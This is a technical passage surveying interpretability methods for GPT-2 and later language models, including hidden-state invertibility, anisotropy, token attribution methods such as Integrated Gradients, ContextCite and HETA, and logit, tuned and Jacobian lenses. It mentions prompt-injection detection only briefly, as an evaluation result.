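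A later result shows that "lost" is too strong a word. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives different final lists of numbers for any two different prompts. For prompts *s* and *s′* and weights *θ*, let *r* be the list at the last position, and consider the squared distance:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

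The functions in the network are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so *h* is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is ruled out because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of falling in that set, and the proof shows that gradient descent doesn't move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same final list. In GPT-2 small, the smallest distances between prompts grew with depth. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof.

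Both findings can be true. Voita and colleagues looked at clusters and nearest neighbors, which reflect the most prominent differences between lists, while the proof covers any difference, however small. GPT-2 therefore keeps the full text in some form, but the current token may no longer be easy to identify, and the proof doesn't show that the model uses everything it keeps.

### Are GPT-2's vectors all alike?

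Researchers often judge whether a model treats two words as similar by comparing their lists of numbers, or vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports a problem with using cosine similarity to compare word vectors in GPT-2. Two words picked at random had an average similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors seemed to lie in a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy. BERT's vectors also crowded together, but less.

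He then subtracted the average similarity of random words from his other measurements. After this correction, GPT-2's vectors for the same word in different sentences were less alike than BERT's, and in the last layer their similarity was close to zero. Words from the same sentence were no more similar than random words in GPT-2, while in BERT they were more similar by at least 0.2 in nearly every layer. He also reduced each word's vectors to a single vector and compared the results with human ratings of word similarity. On the standard SimLex-999 test, the first layer of BERT scored .315 and the first layer of GPT-2 scored .174, below the .194 of GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

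Much of this apparent evidence that GPT-2's representations are harder to interpret comes from how similarity is measured. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into the contributions of the vector's 768 numbers. In GPT-2's last layer, three of them accounted for 97% of the average similarity between random words. Setting these "rogue dimensions" to zero barely changed GPT-2's predictions. In all the models they tested, rogue dimensions responded strongly to periods or to the first position in the text.

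The fix is simple. For each of the 768 numbers, one subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

After this step, the similarities matched human judgments better in every layer of GPT-2, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's other analyses and found them extremely sensitive to the rogue dimensions, so his contrast between GPT-2 and BERT is less certain than it first appeared.

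BERT has the same problem. One dimension accounted for 88% of the average similarity in its second-to-last layer. Without that dimension, the similarities between words explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) likewise traced the crowding in BERT and RoBERTa, a related encoder, to a few outlying dimensions.

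Encoders and decoders do still differ somewhat. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) centered the vectors before measuring how much of their variation lay along a single direction. This share peaked in the middle layers of decoders, including GPT-2, but was roughly even across layers in encoders. They left open what the pattern means in practice, and one direction can dominate for harmless reasons. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review evidence that some crowding may even help a model generalize.

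Models can also differ more than their architectures would suggest. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found about 60 times as much anisotropy in gpt-oss-120b as in the next most anisotropic of six modern language models. This anisotropy is a good reason to standardize vectors before comparing them, but it is weak evidence that GPT models as a class are harder to explain.

### Are BERT's embeddings easier to probe?

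In June 2025, Palikhe and colleagues contrasted decoders with encoders, which they said have "stable, easily probed contextual embeddings" (vectors inside the network). They reasoned that BERT, an encoder, combines context from both sides because it is trained to predict hidden words, and that explaining BERT doesn't require explaining generation.

The second point is right, but it concerns the task more than the vectors. It is doubtful that BERT's vectors are "stable", since a word's vector varies with its context, as it should. Adding a word to the end of a sentence can change BERT's vectors for all the earlier words, but it doesn't change GPT-2's.

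"Easily probed" is accurate in that probes are easy to run. A researcher freezes the model and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something such as each word's part of speech from the model's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information. Palikhe and colleagues report that Tenney and others used this method to show that BERT improves on older word vectors, with larger gains for grammar than for meaning.

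But a probe can score well by memorizing the labels it was trained on. Hewitt and Liang showed this with control tasks, in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. BERT can't have learned labels that someone made up afterward, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. High accuracy on parts of speech could come about the same way. Even when a probe hasn't memorized its labels, its accuracy shows only that the information is present, not that BERT uses it.

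Some methods, such as perturbed masking (also described by Palikhe and colleagues), don't require training a probe. Researchers hide one word from BERT, then hide a second as well, and measure how much BERT's vector for the first word changes. Repeating this for all pairs gives a table of influences, from which Wu and others reconstructed much of a sentence's grammar. This suits BERT better than GPT-2, because BERT was trained on text with hidden words. GPT-2 has no blank marker, so hiding a word means deleting or replacing it, which may produce a text unlike anything it was trained on.

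The methods that score input words have known faults on BERT too. One group applied LIME to a BERT model that detects fake news. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Its scores need not add up to BERT's output, and a word that is absent can still get a score. Since LIME picks the alterations at random, two runs can also give different scores. SHAP avoids the first two problems by averaging a word's effect over all combinations of the other words. A 20-token review has $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of tokens, so programs usually estimate the average. SHAP also needs a rule for what replaces a missing word, and Zhao and colleagues note that it is unclear how to choose one.

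Palikhe and colleagues report that when other researchers adapted SHAP to BERT and showed people the results for tweets, the participants slightly preferred LIME's explanations overall. So people may prefer an explanation that is less faithful.

### Where decoders are easier to study

The causal mask also helps researchers. In GPT-2, a change at the fifth position can affect only that position and later ones. In BERT, the fifth position can influence the second in one layer and the second can influence the fifth in the next, so it is harder to tell which influenced the other first. In a six-token text, each GPT-2 head has 21 possible links between positions, including links from a position to itself, compared with 36 for each BERT head.

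Nikolaou and colleagues used this property to recover the exact text from GPT-2's activations. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so their algorithm tries tokens until one gives a matching vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. A five-token prompt takes at most 5 × 50,257 tries, or about 250,000. Without the mask, one might have to search through about $3 \times 10^{23}$ whole prompts. The algorithm needs the vectors from every position, not just the last.

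The Progressive Inference method uses the same property to explain GPT-type classifiers. As Palikhe and colleagues describe it, a classifier on top of the network can make a prediction at every position, using only the words up to that point. One pass over a 20-token review therefore gives 20 predictions. If the negative score jumps at "dull", that word probably contributed to it. BERT would need a separate pass for each shortened review. However, the scores for partial reviews may be unreliable if the model learned to classify only complete ones.

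Decoders also have an output that is convenient to interpret. GPT-2 uses its final vector at each position to score the next token, so researchers can turn that vector into a ranked list of words, and they often do the same with vectors from earlier layers. BERT has a similar output for hidden tokens, but a BERT classifier replaces it with scores for a few labels. A list of likely next words gives much more detail about what the network has computed than a score such as "78% negative".

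In September 2025, Palikhe and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability "particularly well-suited" to decoders, because one-way attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, makes the flow of information easier to trace. Both mechanistic studies in their overview table used GPT-2 rather than BERT, but that may be partly because researchers prefer to study the kind of model most people now use. Running the same method on BERT-large and GPT-2 medium would better test how much one-way attention helps.

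## Which words in the prompt led to the answer?

Choosing the next token is a classification task with about 50,000 labels, so researchers can explain one step of a GPT model with methods built for classifiers. These methods produce an attribution, a list with one score per input token. The scores are harder to interpret than those for a BERT classifier, because a GPT model has far more options to choose from and some of its input tokens are ones it generated.

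### Deletion, gradients and Integrated Gradients

The most direct method is to delete a token and run the model again. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the logit of a next token *y* after the text *x*, and let $x_{\neg i}$ be the text without token *i*. The token's score is the drop in the logit:

$$S_i = q(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x_{\neg i})$$

Deleting tokens one at a time takes *n* extra runs of the model for a text of *n* tokens. It also misses tokens that duplicate each other. If a prompt mentions Paris twice, deleting either mention may change nothing because the other is still there. Both then score near zero, even if deleting them together would change the answer.

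Gradients take less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives them for all tokens. A token's gradient measures how fast the logit would change if someone slightly adjusted the numbers in the token's embedding. A common score, gradient × input, is the dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding.

But a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. For example, the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ has a gradient of 0 at $x = 2$ because a small change to $x$ has no effect, yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Networks have flat regions like this too, so a token can matter a lot but get a gradient score near zero.

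*Integrated Gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole drop. More generally, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

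For text, the baseline can be a list of zeros in place of each embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. Programs approximate the integral with 20 or more steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. The scores depend on the choice of baseline, and the points between the baseline and the prompt don't correspond to real text.

### Why "barking" and not "crying"?

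In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because a verb after it must end in "-ing". But it would matter just as much for "crying" or "walking", so the score doesn't explain why GPT-2 picked "barking".

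Their solution is to name a rival token, called a foil, and explain the difference between the two. For deletion, the score of token *i* for a target *t* against a foil *f* becomes:

$$S^*_i = \big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

In an invented example, deleting "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, while deleting "dog" lowers them by 3 and 0.5. Each word's score is the difference between the two drops, so "from" scores 0 and "dog" scores 2.5. The gradient methods change in the same way, by taking the gradient of the difference between the two logits. In the real GPT-2 example, "dog" favored "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favored "barking" over "walking".

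The difference between two logits is also easy to interpret, because the softmax denominator cancels:

$$z_t - z_f = \ln \frac{P(t)}{P(f)}$$

After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of .44 and "the" a probability of .33, so their logits differ by about .29. The logits of the other 50,255 tokens don't affect this difference.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar determines which earlier word should decide the choice, in this case "Katherine". On both GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores matched this expected evidence better overall than the ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. The advantage was usually larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. The test assumes that the model relies on the same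 evidence a grammarian would, so it partly measures plausibility.

Ten graduate students in machine learning also tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favored. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The contrastive version's gain over the plain one was statistically significant but small. In the half of the cases where GPT-2 had favored the wrong word, the students were right only 52% of the time even with contrastive explanations, barely better than chance.

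The user also has to choose the foil, and a different foil gives a different explanation. Yin and Neubig used this to study GPT-2. They compared the same target word with thousands of foils and grouped the foils that had similar explanations. When the target was "he", female pronouns formed a group, which suggests that GPT-2 uses much the same evidence to rule them all out. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) later broke contrastive explanations down by layer, for example to explain why GPT-2 XL continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" instead of "have".

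### Attention maps and the first token

Attention maps were among the earliest ways people tried to explain GPT-2. BertViz, a tool that Jesse Vig released in 2019, draws a line from each token to the earlier tokens it attends to, with stronger lines for larger attention weights. GPT-2 small produces 144 of these maps for every text, one per attention head.

In many attention maps, most of the weight goes to the first token, whatever that token is. The attention weights in a GPT-2 head must sum to one even when no token is useful, and the first position is a convenient place for the weight because every later position can attend to it. The causal mask also prevents the first position from containing information about the rest of the text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the start-of-text marker as an "attention sink" that takes up attribution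 without carrying content. A reader who took the map literally would wrongly conclude that the first token explains nearly all of the answer.

The first token shows why a large attention weight doesn't always mean a large effect. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and these vectors can differ greatly in length. A weight of 0.8 on a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a value of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4, five times as long. Attention to the position of "dog" also isn't necessarily attention to the word itself, because by layer 8 the vector at that position holds information from earlier words too.

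Attention is still weak evidence of influence. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* compared several methods' token rankings against an experiment on GPT-J that replaced the internal contributions of chosen context tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of successive layers, had a rank correlation of .49 with these effects, and gradients had .41. Attention's usefulness also varies between models. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) scored the sentences of a document by summing attention over all heads and layers. This worked almost as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

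### What question do the scores answer?

All the methods so far explain one prediction from whatever text came before it. When a model has already written part of its answer, that text includes its own words. Nguyen uses a translation to show what this does to attribution. The prompt is 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and the model writes "Le chien est noir." One can ask at least three questions about this output, and Integrated Gradients gives each a different answer:

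| Question | Tokens that can receive a score | What Integrated Gradients finds |
|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir"? | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Mostly "Le chien est" |
| Which part of the prompt accounts for "noir", given the words already written? | The prompt only | Mostly "black" |
| Which part of the prompt accounts for the whole sentence? | The prompt only | One set of scores for all four words |

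For the second question, "Le chien est" stays in the input, but the method doesn't vary it along the path, so it gets no score.

Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with an "Attribution Contract" that specifies five things:

- the quantity it explains, such as a logit or a probability
- what it holds fixed
- which output it is about
- how the model generates text
- which tokens can receive a score

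To measure how much this matters, he applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, as it answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier words got 29% of the total, the question got 25%, and the system prompt got 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the start-of-text marker, so the first-token effect isn't limited to attention maps.

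The 29% measures how much the words the model had already written helped predict the next one, and the prompt may well have led the model to write those words. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from such figures that the prompt did not matter. Suppose a misleading sentence in a source document leads a model to invent a fact in its summary, but nearly all the attribution for that fact goes to the summary's preceding words. Someone might conclude that the document played no part and try to fix how the model generates text.

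Holding the written words fixed also changed the order of the prompt's own tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of .63, and only a little over half of the top five tokens were the same. Even the choice between a logit and a log-probability mattered, with a correlation of .57. The gradient of the log-probability subtracts a weighted average over the whole vocabulary:

$$\nabla \ln P(t) = \nabla z_t - \sum_v P(v)\, \nabla z_v$$

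Explaining a token's probability is a kind of contrastive explanation, because it compares the token with every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by its probability. Explaining the token's logit involves no such comparison.

### Tracing influence through the written words

Holding the written words fixed stops them from getting credit, but it also leaves out whatever the prompt contributed through them. CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, passes that credit back to the prompt. It works in three steps:

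1. Use any ordinary attribution method to score all earlier tokens for each token the model wrote.
2. Replace negative scores with zero and divide each token's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Pass the share of every written token back to the tokens that led to it, until all the credit is on the prompt.

Take a prompt of two tokens, *a* and *b*. The first written token depends .9 on *a* and .1 on *b*. The second depends .1 on *a*, .1 on *b* and .8 on the first written token. The direct scores for the second token are tied at .1 each. With the indirect influence added, they are:

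$$a: \; .1 + .8 \times .9 = .82 \qquad\qquad b: \; .1 + .8 \times .1 = .18$$

For longer texts, let *A* be the matrix of normalized scores, with one row per token. The total influence along all paths is:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward through the text.

The CAGE experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test inserted copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of math word problems. It measured how many of the real sentences got a roughly equal share of the credit for the final answer. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Nearly all the large gains came when the underlying method deleted or replaced text. With Integrated Gradients, one model's score rose from .55 to .64, another's rose from .38 to .41,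 and the other two got slightly worse. In tests that deleted the highest-scoring sentences first, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Because CAGE discards negative scores, a word that made the answer less likely looks the same as one that had no effect. Keeping the negative scores made the calculation unstable, with signs flipping back and forth along the paths. The scores must also add up to 1, so CAGE always assigns full credit to the prompt, even when a model answers mainly from what it learned in training.

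CAGE also passes influence back in fixed proportions. In the French example, the model might write "Le" partly because of "French", which sets the language, and partly because of "dog", since *chien* is masculine. If "Le" then affects "noir" only through its gender, all the credit for that effect should go to "dog". CAGE would split it between "French" and "dog" in the same proportions as for "Le".

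### ContextCite, ReAGent, Progressive Inference and HETA

ContextCite scores whole sentences of the supplied text. It deletes a random half or so of them, measures the probability *p* of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ln \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} - b - w \cdot v_i \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

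Here $v_i$ has a 1 for each sentence kept in run *i* and a 0 for each one deleted. The weights *w* are the scores. The last term pushes most scores to zero, which makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while deleting the sentences one at a time would take 98 runs.

ContextCite doesn't need access to the model's internals. It needs only the probability of a given answer, though an interface that reports just a few likely next tokens generally won't provide it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and one-at-a-time deletion on two models and three datasets. When they hid malicious instructions in a text, ContextCite ranked the planted passage first more than 95% of the time. It can give every sentence a score near zero, which suggests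 that the answer came from training. When it explains a later statement in an answer, it keeps the earlier words fixed, so it misses the prompt's indirect influence through those words, which CAGE tries to recover.

*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time deletion, for example by running the deletions on a smaller model, but the scores are less faithful to the original model. ReAGent, which Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan published in 2024, replaces words instead of deleting them. It takes the replacements from RoBERTa, the relative of BERT, so that the altered text still looks natural. Progressive Inference, the method for classifiers that compares predictions at successive positions, needs the least computation of the four.

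HETA uses the model's internals most heavily. Its score for token *i* combines three measurements:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

- $M_i$ traces attention from the token to the prediction and takes the size of the value vectors into account.
- $S_i$ uses second derivatives (the Hessian matrix), which can detect influence where the gradient is zero.
- $I_i$ is the change in the next-token probabilities when the token is masked.

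*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* compared all four methods on GPT-J, using texts in which distracting sentences separate two related words. Soft-NC, the first score in the table, measures how much the model's output changes when the input is perturbed according to the attribution. AOPC, the second, measures how quickly the prediction gets worse as tokens are deleted, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Higher values are better for both scores.

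| Method | Work per explanation | Access needed | Soft-NC | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | One pass | Attention weights | 0.41 | .53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 or more forward and backward passes | Weights | 1.87 | .52 |
| ContextCite | 32 or more passes | Probability of a given answer | 1.42 | .54 |
| ReAGent | Repeated passes on altered text, plus RoBERTa | Output probabilities | 1.68 | .57 |
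| Progressive Inference | One pass | Predictions at every position | 1.35 | Not reported |
| HETA | One pass per input token, plus second derivatives | Weights | 10.3 | .60 |

HETA's running time is hard to judge. It reportedly takes 455 seconds to process 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each on one A100 processor, or less than half a second per text. But masking every token in turn requires 512 runs of a model with 6 billion parameters, about $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations per text. That would take around ten seconds at the processor's top speed, or about five if the program reused earlier results perfectly. Either the program masks only some of the tokens or the reported times are too low.

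### Where the tests disagree

HETA is about six times as good as ReAGent on Soft-NC but only 5% better on AOPC, on the same model and dataset. Integrated Gradients beats ReAGent on Soft-NC but comes last on AOPC. HETA is probably better than the others, since it came first on both measures, but the size of its lead depends almost entirely on which measure is used.

A third test in the same study used paragraphs made of an irrelevant story and a passage containing the answer to a question. The score was the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story. On GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80, ReAGent 3.60 and Integrated Gradients −0.34. The attributions HETA gives to words are never negative and add up to 1 over the paragraph, so its score couldn't exceed 1. The published numbers must be on some other scale, which makes the gaps between methods hard to interpret.

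Some tests also favor methods that resemble them. If a test deletes the single most important sentence, deleting one sentence at a time is the best possible method by definition. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict the effect of deleting random groups of sentences, which is what ContextCite learns to predict. That doesn't make their result wrong. The test is the right one for someone who wants to know what would happen without certain sentences, but it is weaker evidence of how the model used them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adapted the same fitting procedure to single tokens.

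Completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful. In OLMoE, the router can switch experts along the Integrated Gradients path, and gradients don't capture the resulting jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should add up to was 47%. Keeping the same experts throughout reduced it to 17%. (In a masked diffusion model, which doesn't write from left to right, the gap generally shrank as Nguyen added steps.) Yet in deletion tests, OLMoE's rankings beat random ones for 91% of the predicted tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use routers, so their Integrated Gradients scores may well fail to add up too.

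Two attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared the prompt words behind a model's answer with those behind its explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the two was .18 with LIME, which alters the text at random, and .42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. They then trained models to bring the two sets of words closer. The improvement carried over to new subjects but not from one method to the other, so the methods seem to measure different kinds of relevance.

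An ordinary attribution gives each token one score, which may also be too simple because it doesn't show which tokens work together. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, studied a small transformer that adds whole numbers. When its input contained "−5", the 5 had little effect alone, and most of its score came from its combination with the minus sign. Scoring pairs of tokens would show these combinations, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs.

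## What can be read from the model's intermediate layers?

Attribution scores rank the words in a prompt, but they don't show what the model computed from those words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a good attribution might give high scores to "legs" and "webs", but it couldn't show whether the model used "spider" as an intermediate step to reach "8". To find out, researchers try to turn the numbers in the residual stream between layers into words.

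### The logit lens

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the simplest way to do this, in *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens takes the last steps of GPT-2's prediction and applies them to an earlier layer:

1. Run the model on a text as usual.
2. Take the residual stream at one position after a middle layer.
3. Rescale it as the model rescales its final list, a step called LayerNorm.
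4. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and see which tokens score highest.

Steps 3 and 4, plus a softmax, make up the model's readout, *R*:

$$R(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)\, W_U\big)$$

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $F_k$ what a later layer *k* adds to it. Then:

$$\text{model's output} = R\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{logit lens} = R(h_\ell)$$

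The lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 XL, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Two positions show how the top guess changed on the way up:

| Text ends in | A guess from earlier layers | Final guess | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" | "oregressive" |
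| "model with 175" | "million" | a comma | "billion" |

The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses, and by the middle layers the model's eventual choice was often near the top of the list. One exception was a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top only in the very last layers.

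The readout almost never resembled the current token, even after the first layer, which fits what Voita and colleagues found. But the token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, much higher than most tokens would rank by chance.

### Why the lens suits GPT-2 better than BERT

A middle layer may not make sense when read as if it were the last. nostalgebraist points out that a network could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its numbers at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense. GPT-2 probably avoids this because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and because a common training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over one big one. Training also pushes the final list of numbers at every position toward predicting the next token, so the readout has a clear meaning throughout the text.

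BERT is a worse fit because it applies LayerNorm after each addition, so its stream is not a plain running sum. It also learns to predict only selected tokens, so a readout at any other position has no obvious meaning. One could still apply BERT's word-prediction output to its middle layers at a blanked-out word. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens and their improvement on it are mainly for models that apply LayerNorm before each layer's computation, and they tested only models that predict the next token.

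### The tuned lens

The logit lens is unreliable even on next-token models. Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several later models. On one passage, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On the smallest OPT and on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

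One reason the logit lens can misread a middle layer is that the later layers may add nearly the same vector whatever the text is, and the lens leaves this vector out. Another is that the coordinates can change between layers. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and the final readout treated the first as evidence for "cat" and the second as evidence for "dog". If a middle layer stored them in the opposite order, the lens would read (5, 1) as "cat" when the model would go on to predict "dog".

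The tuned lens corrects both problems with one learned matrix $A_\ell$ and one learned constant $b_\ell$ per layer:

$$\text{tuned lens} = R(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the cat and dog example, $A_\ell$ would swap the two numbers. For GPT-2 small, it has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. Training adjusts the matrix and the constant until the lens's probabilities $q_\ell$ come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities *p*, by minimizing:

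$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The lens is trained to predict the model's own output, not the word that actually came next. Unlike with an ordinary probe, learning facts that the model has not learned would therefore not reduce its training loss.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens in every family of models they tried. To check that it relied on the same information as the model, they searched the residual stream for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, another EleutherAI model, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of .89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

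They also used the lens to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in a text. Detection based on the layer-by-layer predictions was almost perfect on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler statistic from a single middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine.

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can show the answer before the model has computed it. This is a drawback for anyone trying to follow the computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars".

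| Lens | Top words, from lower to higher layers |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onward |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

Their own method, the Jacobian lens of July 2026, doesn't learn to predict anything. It measures what would happen if one slightly changed a number in a middle layer: how much would each number in the final residual stream change, at the same position and at every later one? The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. The lens uses its average over many texts:

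$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right] \qquad\qquad \text{Jacobian lens} = R(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here *t* is the position of the change and *t′* the position of its effect. The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Suppose a small increase in one number raises a final number by three times that increase in one text and lowers it by an amount equal to the increase in another. The rates are 3 and −1, and their average is 1. Averaging keeps the effects that many contexts share and cancels those peculiar to a single text. The method produces a list of words that the activation would generally make the model more likely to write, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens.

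On the prompt about the web-spinning animal, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively higher layers.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the method more broadly by writing six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, including two-step facts, arithmetic, misspelled words and questions in other languages. The Jacobian lens found the hidden word more reliably than the other two lenses on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and on passages that hint at an unnamed concept, and substantial on the rest. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was only a period or a line break.

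The Jacobian lens can only show concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A readout that lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise.

*J-Lens*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, tested how well the Jacobian lens recovers GPT-2's own next token. It did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This result counts less against the method because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, and the post didn't test hidden steps. The Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens on the next five tokens, which counts more against it.

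The post also shows that a lens can get a misleadingly good score by guessing common tokens. A version that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix entries seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses were nearly all commas, spaces and other filler.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

*R-lens* gives good evidence that much of the noise in the Jacobian lens's early-layer readings came from the lens rather than the model. Computing a Jacobian means working backward through every layer above, and errors build up on the way. The R-lens changes this backward calculation, for example by treating the LayerNorm scaling factor as a constant. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens but not until layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested and the largest advantage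 on the biggest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters).

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) added a second correction in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens weights every position in its sample equally, though some positions contribute very noisy rates of change. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, so there is still one matrix per layer. In practice, this weighting mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens changes and a filter for spurious words. In their tests, it found hidden steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though Anthropic presents these updates as preliminary.

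### Does the model use what a lens finds?

A readout, like a successful probe, shows that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes.

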